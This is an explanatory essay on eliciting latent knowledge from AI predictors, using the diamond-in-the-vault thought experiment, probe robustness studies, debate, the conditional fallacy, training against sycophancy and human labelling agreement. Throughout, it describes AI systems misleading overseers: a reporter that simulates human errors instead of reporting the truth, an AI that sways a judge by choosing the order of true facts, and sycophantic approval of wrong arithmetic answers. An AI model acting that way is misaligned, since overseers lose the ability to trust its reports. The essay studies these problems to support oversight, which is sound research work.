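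Unfamiliar wording can make the answer to a clear question harder to elicit. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, or using the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They also negated statements, which reverses the correct answer but leaves it just as definite. They used perplexity to measure how far each altered set was from the training data, and trained new probes on the altered statements so that a low score would not just mean an old probe had failed to adapt. On simple, unaltered statements, two kinds of probe and direct prompting all scored at least 0.96 for one Llama model. All three did worse as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in all four model families tested, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark.

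A statement that a city is in France is just as definitely true or false when it contains a typo. These results undermine confidence in the probe, so high perplexity is a reason to doubt the reporter's answer, not to conclude that the question has no answer. Haller and colleagues also checked that perplexity was measuring familiarity. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

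Low perplexity gives little assurance either, since a small change to a familiar sentence can reverse a probe's answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on the simplest factual statements, which were almost perfect from the fourth layer onward. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to zero, systematically labeling true statements false and false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who tested an early-layer probe only on the original statements would have missed this reversal.

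Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested larger differences in subject matter. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths and found that a probe trained on one kind often did poorly on another. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so the models did represent something common to them. They also measured how close two domains were by the similarity between their probes' directions in activation space. This similarity predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would do in the other's domain (*R*² = 0.98). But developers need a probe for each domain to calculate it, and training a probe ordinarily requires labels, which they don't have in trustworthy form outside the easy set.

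### Statements that are neither true nor false

Familiarity and clarity often go together in everyday life, so a test that tracks one can seem to track the other. To tell them apart, an experiment needs some familiar statements that have no true-or-false answer.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) labelled statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as "true", "false" or "neither". The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on "true" and "false" often confidently classified the "neither" statements as one or the other, even with an added procedure that let the probes abstain. A probe trained on all three categories did much better, and its results suggest that the models represent "neither"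 separately from both truth and falsehood.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define this third signal, "neither", by what the model has learned, so it is not the marker that narrow elicitation needs. A statement φ is "neither" when *P*(φ | *K*) and *P*(not-φ | *K*) both fall below their thresholds, where *K* is the model's knowledge. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which anyone can show to be false with a map. A model that never came across Bissau in training would have no support for the statement or its negation, so the statement would count as "neither" for that model. A hidden fact that the predictor has not worked out would also count as "neither".

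The experiment also varies familiarity and clarity together, because the true and false statements use real names and the others use made-up ones. The three-way probe may therefore be detecting unfamiliar names. A diamond stuck in a doorway involves no unfamiliar names, and the predictor may represent its position to the millimeter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

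Fiction lets researchers hold one of the two factors steady. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements containing invented names with statements containing fictional names that models had probably seen in training, such as Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They classed both kinds of statement as neither true nor false of the real world. They asked 21 models whether a set of true statements were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of the prompt. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model judged true the first time but not the second.

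| Statements added to the prompt | Median retraction rate, city locations | Median retraction rate, word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, imitating the spelling of real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, imitating the spelling of fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, limited to those true in their stories | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements disturbed the models' judgments more, although the familiar ones were no closer to being true of the real world. The equivalent change to a probe's training labels had a much smaller effect, with retraction rates below 0.08 in every domain. The difference in the table comes from familiarity or something correlated with it, and does not show whether a statement has a settled answer. Dies and colleagues could only estimate familiarity, because they had no access to the models' training data.

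"Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is true as a claim about the cartoon. Ying and colleagues treated fictional truth as a kind of truth, while Dies and colleagues put the same sort of statement under "neither" because they were asking about the real world. Both choices are reasonable. However familiar the statement is, a person has to decide which question is being asked before anyone can say whether it has an answer.

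Dies and colleagues then looked for patterns in the true statements that models had retracted. In 15 of the 21 models, they found rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard". In 12 models, they found borderline relationships between everyday words, as in "A violin is a string", which the dataset labels as true. The analysis was exploratory, and another language model proposed the patterns. If the findings are right, a change of answer could alert overseers to some borderline cases made up entirely of familiar words. Overseers could not tell from the change alone whether the cause was an unsettled question or an obscure fact.

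The experiment closest to the diamond in the doorway combines familiar language with questions that have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school-level math problems with political value statements typical of liberals or conservatives. They wanted each method to give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political statements, which they treated as having no objective truth value. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math. A share of 50 percent would mean the political scores were as spread out as the math scores, and a method that was confident only about math would have a share near 100 percent.

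None of the methods that used no labels, or labels only for an easier task, reached 60 percent, even those with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. Those methods could separate good solutions from bad ones, but they were about as confident on political values as on arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods separated the items by source dataset. Disputes over values also differ from uncertainty about where a doorway ends. But the political statements were ordinary prose of a kind common in public debate, so a filter that removed only unfamiliar text would probably have let most of them through.

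## Testing a case by whether humans could check the answer

Precedents gave the right verdict on all five test cases, but only for someone who already knew what had happened in the vault. Under another proposal, a case is clear if humans could, in principle, check the answer, even if nobody ever does. Case A would be clear because an overseer who examined the stone would learn that it was a fake. The diamond in the doorway would be borderline because no measurement would settle the answer.

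### What "in principle" allows

The number of cases that pass depends on how much help the checker gets. The table lists five kinds of help, roughly from least to most generous.

| Help | What it lets people check | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Looking from a better place | Anything a false camera image conceals | Somebody can get there, and looking changes nothing |
| Reliable instruments | Differences that eyes can't detect | The instruments are accurate and nobody has interfered with them |
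| A machine-checked proof | Consequences of a design too complicated to follow | The formal statement matches the question and the real vault |
| Unlimited time | Causes that nobody yet understands | The evidence lasts, and people keep the same concepts |
| Argument between AI systems before a human judge | Questions with too many possibilities for a person to examine | Someone can defend the true answer and find the flaw in a false one |

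An overseer who walks into the vault will see that the camera was showing a false image, but may not recognize a good fake diamond. A jeweler's instrument that measures how quickly a stone conducts heat would catch many fakes. People trust the instrument because it gave the right results on stones they had identified in other ways, but that record is little evidence that it would be right about a stone designed to pass the test.

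A proof checker is a simple program that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. These rules can be applied without understanding the subject, so people can rely on a proof that is too long to read. But somebody must first write "the diamond is in the vault" as a formula. Alex Ray, a researcher who works on aligning language models, discussed the value of automated theorem proving in a collection of short forum posts that opens with *AGI will probably be deployed by a Moral Maze*. A commenter replied that deciding what the specifications should say is not purely mathematical, and that better theorem proving would not help much with the hard parts. Ray agreed that better verification was not enough by itself. If the formula puts the vault's boundary at an exact coordinate, a valid proof can give a definite answer about a diamond in the doorway, even though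 the ordinary question of whether that diamond is in the vault still has no definite answer.

With unlimited time, people could learn how the technology in case B works. Christiano and colleagues compare this kind of task to understanding the code for a simulation of our universe. Working out its rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch the code run might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. Christiano and colleagues don't expect anyone to have time for this, but they want to be convinced that a team with enough time could do it.

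A check that is possible in principle can therefore take too many resources to carry out. Christiano and colleagues think that even with AI assistants that speed up science and explain the results honestly, some knowledge could take fewer resources to acquire by training a predictor than by having the assistants discover and explain it. For instance, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute than training one that only predicts the shape. They want a method that adds little to the resources needed for training, so they can't rely on having explanations of everything the predictor has learned.

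Given more time, people can also change what they mean. After a century of argument about case C, everyone might agree that a diamond ground to dust is no longer "the diamond". The question would then have an answer, but only because people had adopted a convention. To keep C borderline, the test has to give people unlimited time to investigate the vault without letting them revise the concept.

### Sensors that work as intended

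Xu's version of the test avoids this problem by offering much less help. He meant only the answer people would give if the sensors were working as intended, and he thought that describing them as people who "knew what was really going on" might wrongly suggest a very involved process.

Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer in case A. The thief has left the camera alone, so it works as intended and shows an accurate image of a fake. People who see the image will say that the diamond is there. To give the right answer, the sensors would have to include one that can distinguish a diamond from a copy. We could stipulate that sensors work "as intended" only when they lead people to the correct answer, but that comes close to defining the correct answer as the one people give when they are correct.

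Xu had allowed that "any set of observations" might fail to reveal a missing diamond, for instance if tiny robots were filtering what people saw. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Kumar replied that passive observation is impossible, however inclusive "any set" sounds. To observe something, a person has to intervene in the world, if only by choosing which sensor to query. The observations he would want the human to make might include disabling the robots first. Nobody may be able to make the interventions that some other observations require. He suggested it would be instructive to restate the whole discussion without words like "possible" and "can".

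His point leaves two ways to read the test. Under the first, an observation counts if we can describe it, such as seeing the pedestal with no robots in the way. The test then needs a rule about which changes to the world the description may include. Under the second, an observation counts only if some available sequence of actions would produce it. Whether a case is clear then depends on the overseers' equipment. The same diamond theft would be a borderline case for overseers with one camera and a clear case once they bought a second.

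### Applying the test to the five cases

Suppose the overseers can enter the vault, use any existing instrument, consult complete records and investigate for as long as they like. They are not allowed to settle the question by changing what "the diamond" means.

| Case | What would reveal what happened | Could they then answer? | Verdict of the test | Status of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
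| A: swapped for a fake | An instrument that tests the stone | Yes: "no" | Clear | Clear |
| B: removed by unknown technology | A look inside the vault | Yes: "no" | Clear | Clear |
| C: ground to dust that stays in the vault | A look inside the vault | No | Borderline | Borderline |
| D: replaced atom by atom | Instruments and records covering many years | No, by the end | Borderline by the end | Borderline by the end |
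| E: sealed in a case that destroys it on inspection | Nothing, once the case is sealed | No | Borderline | Clear |

The test handles B well because the overseers only need to see that the pedestal is empty, not understand how the diamond left. The test fails only on E, where the answer is "yes" but nobody can confirm it without destroying the diamond.

A question can have a clear answer that nobody is able to check. In E as described, someone might have watched the machine seal the case, so a defender of the test could still count the question as clear. But we can change the example so that the machine also destroys the diamond if anyone watches the sealing. If nobody watches and nobody opens the case, the diamond is still there, but nobody can check that it is.

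Overseers would also have trouble using the test. If they can carry out a check, they get the answer from it and don't need the reporter for that case, although checking a sample of cases could show how often the reporter is right. If they can't, they have to predict what the check would show, and in cases A to D they would be predicting from the same image of a diamond on a pedestal.

### True answers without a usable argument

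Debate gives humans the most help in checking an answer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which has won. Researchers describe how much debate could achieve in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them or to check a solution.

The usual dividing line is between polynomial and exponential growth. If a problem has size *n*, a method that takes *n*² steps is polynomial and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is exponential. For *n* = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 10³⁰. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a checker can verify in polynomial time. An example is whether 100 wedding guests can sit along a table with no two enemies side by side. Finding a seating plan may take an extremely long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each pair of neighbors.

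PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes every problem in NP and is widely believed to include many more. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A complete winning strategy needs a response to every move the opponent might make, so it may be far too long to write down. In a game with 40 moves and ten options at each, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to play.

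Debate makes this manageable. One system claims that the first player can force a win, and the other denies it. They play the game against each other, and the judge only has to follow their 40 moves. If both systems play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to get the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

Real debaters may not play perfectly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) surveys theoretical work on the power and limits of debate, including the problem of obfuscated arguments. In these, a debater splits a false claim into a great many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to find the faulty step, in which case the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one.

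In an online forum exchange about what this means for latent knowledge, one participant had understood the Alignment Research Center's proposal to be about knowledge that is not obfuscated, where some piece of information would change the human's mind about a plan and the AI should reveal it. They asked how any method could elicit obfuscated knowledge, where a human can't comprehend the only true explanation.

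The other, who referred to the center's examples as "our examples", thought elicitation did have to deal with obfuscated knowledge. The predictor's network might work "just because", with no further reason a person could follow. A convincing argument that the diamond is in the room would have to show both that the network explains reality well and that it implies the diamond is there. They did not think debate could really handle such an argument.

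In terms of computational complexity, they regarded non-obfuscated knowledge as knowledge in NP or PSPACE. A human's judgment might depend on only a polynomial-sized fragment of an exponentially large computation, but there might be no polynomial-sized proof that this fragment is the correct one. Other fragments of similar size could lead the human to a different judgment. In the vault, one fragment might represent where the diamond is and another where it appears to be on camera. Overseers could easily read either, but they would have no short argument showing which answers their question.

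The questioner then asked whether giving people any fragment that led them to the correct conclusion would be enough. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Would elicitation succeed if the system revealed some other fact that made the human reject the plan? The reply was that this reversed the process. The human asks for particular fragments, and the model should report what they actually were, without inventing anything else. It should do this for every fragment of manageable size that the human knows how to ask for. The questioner said this cleared up the misunderstanding, which came from thinking that the system generated the fragments.

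An answer can be short, comprehensible and true even if no argument that humans can follow establishes it. A test that requires such an argument would exclude some of the cases for which people want a reporter. A less restrictive test would require only that people understand the question and the possible answers.

Ray would prefer to avoid the difficulty by building systems that humans can understand throughout development. A commenter on Ray's posts doubted that this could work, because a model of the world has to be huge and a useful system must come up with ideas that have never occurred to humans. The commenter pointed out how hard it would be to explain a superstring to someone in the 19th century. If the commenter is right, capable predictors will keep producing understandable answers from reasoning that people can't follow.

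### When checking changes the case

Case E is an example of a more general problem, which the philosopher Robert Shope identified in 1978 and called the conditional fallacy. It affects attempts to explain what something is like now by what would happen in other circumstances. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives the general form of these explanations:

X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G if it were in circumstances C.

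For example, someone might say that a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. But putting the thing in those conditions may change it. Suikkanen repeats the example of a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever people look at it. The chameleon is green while it sits unobserved on a leaf, but it would look red to anyone who came to see it, so the definition wrongly implies that it is red while unobserved.

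Under the vault version, the diamond is in the vault if overseers who checked would find it there. Suppose a thief keeps the diamond in the next room and has installed a mechanism that slides it back onto the pedestal whenever someone opens the vault door. Overseers find the diamond every time they check, so the definition implies that it is always in the vault, when it is there only during inspections. The definition fails in the opposite direction in Case E, where the diamond is there until somebody checks.

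Changes in the background conditions can cause the same error. Suikkanen discusses a theory on which an act is wrong if people who were perfectly rational in their deliberations would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Such people would never settle a disagreement by coercion, and they would know this about one another, so they would have no reason to forbid coercion in their code. Coercion is therefore not wrong under the theory. Xu's version of the test has a similar problem with the question "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", which is what the overseers most want to know. If the sensors were all working as intended, nobody would have tampered with them, and people would correctly answer "no". We would learn nothing from that answer about the actual camera.

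Suikkanen describes several repairs that philosophers have suggested.

- Crispin Wright's version applies only where the circumstances already hold: if overseers are checking, then the diamond is in the vault if and only if they find it there. This is safe, but it says nothing about cases that nobody checks.
- David Lewis's version specifies times and requires the causes behind the property to stay the same in the imagined circumstances. In E, we could imagine opening the case while its destructive mechanism did nothing. The overseers would then find the diamond, but no one could carry out this observation, as Kumar would point out.
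- Michael Smith's version separates the situation of the person judging from the situation being judged. An ideally informed and rational person considers the actual situation from outside and gives advice about it.

Smith's repair works best for the vault, because the judge never has to enter it. Someone who knew all the facts could say that the diamond is inside the case in E, in the next room in the thief's scheme, and not on the pedestal when the camera feed is false. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar separation for choosing between possible futures. They want people who don't live in a future to evaluate it, so that an AI can't raise its score by making the people who do live there easy to satisfy.

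The judge now needs a description of the facts, and receiving it can change the judge. Philosophers who define a person's reasons by what an ideal version of that person would want face a related problem. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* discusses David Sobel's view that we should ask what this ideal version would advise the actual person to do. Otherwise, we might lose or alter reasons that the person has only because they are not ideal. The ideal version can serve as an adviser only if becoming fully informed has not damaged its judgment.

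An AI that chooses what to tell the judge could do such damage without lying. In case C, it might begin by saying that every grain of the diamond is still inside the vault and that nothing has crossed the threshold, then explain at length how jewelers value loose diamond by weight. The judge might conclude that the diamond is still there. If the AI began instead with a recording of the grinder destroying the gem, the same judge might conclude that the diamond is gone. Even a judge who heard all the facts would have to hear them in some order, and that order could affect the conclusion.

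Christiano and colleagues met the same problem with their paperclip advertisement, whose viewer later found nothing wrong with their own reasoning. They suggest comparing the viewer with versions of the same person who watched other advertisements. Almost all of those versions would think a life of making paperclips was a bad outcome, so the viewer's unusual conclusion would be suspect even if nobody could explain the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues also warn that the typical conclusion can be wrong, because if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the sane conclusion would be the unusual one. Overseers therefore need some idea of the conditions in which human judgment works to use the comparison.

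### Conditioning a model on better oversight

Harris and colleagues used evaluation-conditioned training to try to approximate an ideal judge without having one. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who will reward the response, so the model can learn how the rewarded behavior changes with the evaluator. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the developers used in training.

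Their arithmetic experiment, in which wrongly approved answers fell from about 48 percent to 22 percent, shows how this works. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, and the basic reward depended on the corresponding number *s*.

| Model's response | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | The larger of 1 and *s* | *s* |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

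In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt showed as 33 to 100 percent. When the user was wrong, honesty earned more reward than flattery if *s* was below 1, and less if it was above 1. Across the training prompts, the two earned the same on average. A model without the label could not raise its average reward by changing how often it flattered, which probably explains why its rate of approving wrong answers ended up so close to the 47.4 percent it had before training. A model with accurate labels could learn to be honest when suggestibility was low. Honesty already earned more in half of the training range, so the test at zero extended a pattern the model had seen.

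To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, Harris and colleagues trained other models with randomly assigned labels. These models approved 47.6 percent of wrong answers. Overall accuracy was 73.8 percent with correct labels, 51.5 percent with no labels and 48.4 percent with random labels. The average for correct labels includes the three unsuccessful runs mentioned earlier.

In their other experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on responses to 3,150 pairs of political prompts. Each response reflected one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and had a label naming that position. At test time, the label instead described an unbiased evaluator who gives all political perspectives equal intellectual rigor. On 1,350 new pairs, the model was even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for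 a model trained without labels and 49.4 percent for one trained with random labels.

The original model, which had never trained on the slanted responses, scored 82 percent when given the same unbiased instruction, though it refused to answer more often. Evaluation-conditioned training recovered a little less than half of the even-handedness that ordinary training on the slanted data had removed. The original model's score also suggests that it already had a concept of "unbiased", which the label may have activated. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses, and the researchers treat these results as showing only the direction of the effect.

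The two experiments define an ideal evaluator differently. In the political experiment, the definition is based on equal treatment, with no reference to being right. That is a reasonable standard for contested political questions but would be a poor one for whether a diamond has been stolen. In the arithmetic experiment, the label refers only to suggestibility, but setting *s* to zero in the reward table gives 1 for every correct judgment and 0 for every incorrect one, so the ideal evaluator simply rewards being right. The researchers could build rewards that approached this standard because a computer can check every sum.

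In the vault, developers could calculate such rewards only for the easy set. An evaluator with no suggestibility would approve the answers of both a direct translator and a human simulator on that set. Outside the easy set, the same evaluator could still mistake a good fake for a diamond, so the label would have to describe how much the evaluator can see. Developers might train on evaluators who see one camera, then two, then ten, and at deployment specify one who sees everything.

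Harris and colleagues discuss two objections that would apply to this extension. The first is that a label may describe the evaluator inaccurately, and the model may learn from the inaccuracies. They think it is still easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give perfect feedback. The second is that a model may use the label mainly as a clue to which real evaluation process it faces, and so discount a label describing a process that doesn't exist. They expect models to take even a hypothetical evaluator seriously to some extent, but are uncertain. An evaluator who sees everything in the vault would be a hard test of that expectation, because the model may know that the real overseers have only ten cameras and answer as those overseers would.

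## Testing a case by whether observers would agree on the outcome

The checking test failed on case E because nobody can open the sealed container without destroying the diamond. A proposed test based on agreement avoids this problem. It counts a case as clear if people without AI help would all describe the outcome the same way if they were shown it. Anyone who could see the diamond intact inside its container would say it was still in the vault. If the diamond were stuck in the doorway, some people would say it was still in the vault, some would say it wasn't, and others would say it depends.

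Nobody working on latent knowledge seems to have stated the agreement test in quite this form. The closest is Christiano and colleagues' condition for narrow elicitation, that the answer be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening". The agreement test replaces their one well-informed person with a group, which makes the idea easier to measure because answers can be counted. But people also agree and disagree for reasons unrelated to whether a question is settled.

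### What the observers see

The test is about outcomes because people can recognize many outcomes without understanding how they happened. In case B, observers would not agree on how the unknown technology removed the diamond, but they would all say that it was gone.

The observers also have to see the outcome, because they might all predict it wrongly from the plan alone. Mark Xu gave an example in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. An AI that understands the world far better than people do might know that mixing 1,000 particular chemicals would produce proteins that copy themselves, while people would guess that the mixture does nothing.

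The observers work without AI help because an AI could argue them into agreeing or disagreeing. Christiano and colleagues think a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person uncertain about anything.

"Describe it in the same way" is too loose, because in case C everyone who looked inside would describe a heap of diamond dust, and they would disagree only when asked whether "the diamond" was still in the vault. The observers should therefore answer that question itself. They should also be allowed to answer that it is unsettled, since people who must choose between "yes" and "no" might all give the same answer out of habit. If they all call the question unsettled, the case is borderline.

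Whether observers would agree depends on what they can see. The table compares observers who have only the camera feed with observers who have a full view. Those with a full view can inspect every object without disturbing it and know where each object and its material came from. Nobody has polled people on these cases, so the table's answers are guesses.

| Case | Answers from the camera feed | Answers from a full view | Verdict with a full view | Status of the question |
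|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: swapped for a fake | All "yes" | All "no" | Clear | Clear |
| B: removed by unknown technology | All "yes" | All "no" | Clear | Clear |
| C: ground to dust that stays in the vault | All "yes" | Divided | Borderline | Borderline |
| D: replaced atom by atom | All "yes" | All "yes" at first, divided by the end | Borderline by the end | Borderline by the end |
| E: sealed in a case that destroys it on inspection | Divided or unsure | All "yes" | Clear | Clear |

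Observers who see only the camera feed agree about how things look, but they give the wrong answer in A and B and don't notice that anything is unsettled in C and D. When the observers have a full view, the test gives the right verdict in all five cases.

Case D shows that outcomes and methods are hard to separate completely. Observers who saw only the final state would see a real diamond and all answer "yes". To judge the case, they need to know that the atoms are new, but not how the machine moved them. One advantage of the test here is that nobody has to say which atom made the difference. The share of observers who answer "yes" could fall gradually from 100 to 60 percent over the years, but somebody would still have to decide how much agreement is enough.

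Overseers of a working system don't see everything that happens, so they could only guess whether observers who did would agree on the outcome. Developers choosing training examples can stage the events themselves, show people everything that happened, and see whether they agree.

### Unanimous mistakes and needless disagreements

Observers can all agree and still be wrong. A good fake would fool everyone who examined it by eye, and whole societies once blamed disease on miasma. Xu described a harder case, in which someone replaces a person with a copy that makes subtly different moral judgments. The copy would pass every check people knew how to make, so observers would agree that it was the original.

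Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model of labelling that helps to explain why agreement can't reveal such mistakes. They treat each label as a measurement that may contain several kinds of error:

*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

*Y* is the label a person gives, and *μ* is the true label. *β* is error from the item itself, for example because the item is confusing. *ρ* is error from the person's habits or lack of expertise, and *σ* is a passing slip caused by something like tiredness.

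Suppose several people label the same item, using 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". They share *μ* and *β*, so their answers can differ only through *ρ* and *σ*. If a fake fools everyone, *μ* is 0, *β* is 1, and every answer is 1. Adding more people does not change *β*.

People can also disagree about a clear case. Christiano and colleagues imagine one person operating the vault and trying to fool another who is watching. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them to hack the camera. The observer thinks of three different flaws, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The two disagree about whether anyone has tampered with the camera, even though the operator clearly has.

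In the same example, the observers can all make the same mistake. Suppose 20 observers each think of three flaws at random, so each has a 3 percent chance of thinking of the right one. The chance that all 20 miss it, and so agree on the wrong answer, is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. If they do, adding the operator to the panel would make a clear case look disputed.

When people know different things, Christiano and colleagues suggest having each person label the cases they understand. This is sensible, but it gives up on general agreement and requires a way to tell who understands what. Charlie Steiner raised a related worry in the comments on the announcement. He accepted an approach limited to judgments that humans are basically competent to make, but objected to assuming, until something goes wrong, that they are competent at every judgment of interest.

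Carelessness also causes observers to disagree about clear cases. If each of 50 observers has an independent 1 percent chance of slipping, at least one will slip in about 39 percent of clear cases, and a rule requiring unanimity would exclude that 39 percent. A usable test has to allow for slips, for instance by letting people reconsider their answers.

### Telling ambiguity from error in human labels

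Language researchers have spent years investigating why people label the same item differently. Much of their evidence comes from a task called natural language inference, in which people read two sentences, assume the first is true, and judge whether the second is true, false or undetermined.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the common assumption that disagreement on this task is just noise around one right answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

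They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted the rest with one bell curve, then with a mixture of several. If the raters were all aiming at the same answer, the extra curves should not help predict the ratings set aside. For most pairs they didn't, but for 20 percent of the pairs, the mixture included a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two fits differed, the mixture usually predicted the set-aside ratings better. In one example, raters disagreed over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

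Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then checked whether the raters disagreed because they lacked context. They collected new ratings in which people saw single words, sentences or a paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. People agreed, for example, that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", but they split when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. The researchers suggest that people with little context use the same default reading. They call the experiment exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

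Similarly, observers in case C would agree while they see only a false image and disagree once they see the dust. Showing people more can remove a shared mistake, but it can also reveal a disagreement about meaning that nobody had noticed.

A second cluster of answers might still come from people who misread the sentences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such errors from real differences of interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 items, giving 1,933 labels in total, and wrote a sentence explaining each one. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all the labels and explanations without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still approved of their own explanation.

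In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the second sentence true, one labelled it false, and two said that the text didn't show whether it was true. On review, the first two annotators each rejected their own explanation. This left only the third answer, and the disagreement had come from careless reading.

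| Labels included | Agreement | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All the original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those that their own authors still approved | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators approved | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Removing labels that other people reject is bound to raise agreement, so the second row is better evidence that some disagreement was error. Of the 500 items, 188 (37.6 percent) had at least one label identified as an error in the review. But many items still had more than one label that the person who gave it would defend. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection known for disagreement, so these rates would be too high for ordinary questions.

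Chew and colleagues applied their model to the same data and found evidence for each source of error described above. They also extended it to tasks in which the true label may differ from person to person, and developed a way to assess whether a task behaves as if it has one truth or several. Whether a panel agrees also depends partly on who is on it. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), the four people in the VariErr study used the labels in different proportions and were not interchangeable.

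For the vault, these studies suggest asking people twice and giving them the same facts in between. An observer who changes an answer the second time probably made a mistake the first time. If a stable disagreement disappears once everyone has the same information, the observers had been missing a fact. If it persists, as it probably would in case C between people who mean the stone and people who mean the material, the question may well be unsettled. This procedure would not reveal a mistake that everyone makes both times.

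### Penalizing only clear mistakes

Christiano and colleagues' scoring rule for training includes some of this caution, because it gives an answer a loss of 1 only if a human finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. The table applies the rule to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" with "yes" and "no" as the alternatives.

| What happened | Human's judgment | Loss for "yes" | Loss for "no" |
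|---|---|---|---|
| A thief took the diamond in plain view | "Yes" is clearly worse | 1 | 0 |
| The diamond is stuck in the doorway | Neither is clearly worse | 0 | 0 |
| A thief left a fake that fools the human | "No" is clearly worse | 0 | 1 |

The rule works as intended in the first two rows. The third row remains a problem because an honest reporter receives the penalty and a human simulator doesn't.

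The rule is hard to apply to probabilities. Suppose the diamond stays in the room, after one reporter gave this a probability of 10 percent and another gave it 90 percent. It is hard to call the first answer unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues would have the reporter answer questions about one particular version of events, sampled from the predictor's distribution over possible events, so that each answer can be right or wrong.

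A panel could apply the same rule, assigning a loss of 1 only when every member finds the answer clearly worse. This would remove most careless slips, but those do relatively little harm. When a person mislabels an easy case at random, the honest reporter and the human simulator both give the right answer and receive the same penalty. Christiano and colleagues are more concerned about systematic errors, which a human simulator can learn to copy. Panel members are likely to share these errors, so requiring agreement would remove fewer of them.

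### How much error training can tolerate

Christiano and colleagues want an error rate well below one in 10,000 for a method that needs 10,000 examples. Even at one in 10,000, the training set would contain one wrong label on average, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance of no wrong labels, developers would need an error rate of about one in 195,000. They could accept more errors if the training method already favored honest reporters.

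The target would be easier to reach if the reporter needed fewer examples. But Christiano and colleagues warn that it may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where honest translation is complicated. Some ways of learning from less data might also favor the human simulator.

They also consider a training set of a billion examples, which would require an error rate of around one in a billion. They don't think this level of confidence is extraordinary for the plainest cases, especially if an AI critic points out ways the person might be wrong. The critic would often leave people too unsure to judge, which is acceptable as long as enough confident cases remain. But people would then be labeling cases with AI help rather than on their own.

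Developers might hope to confirm a low error rate by sampling. Suppose they draw *n* cases at random from some class, show each one to a panel, and never find a disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

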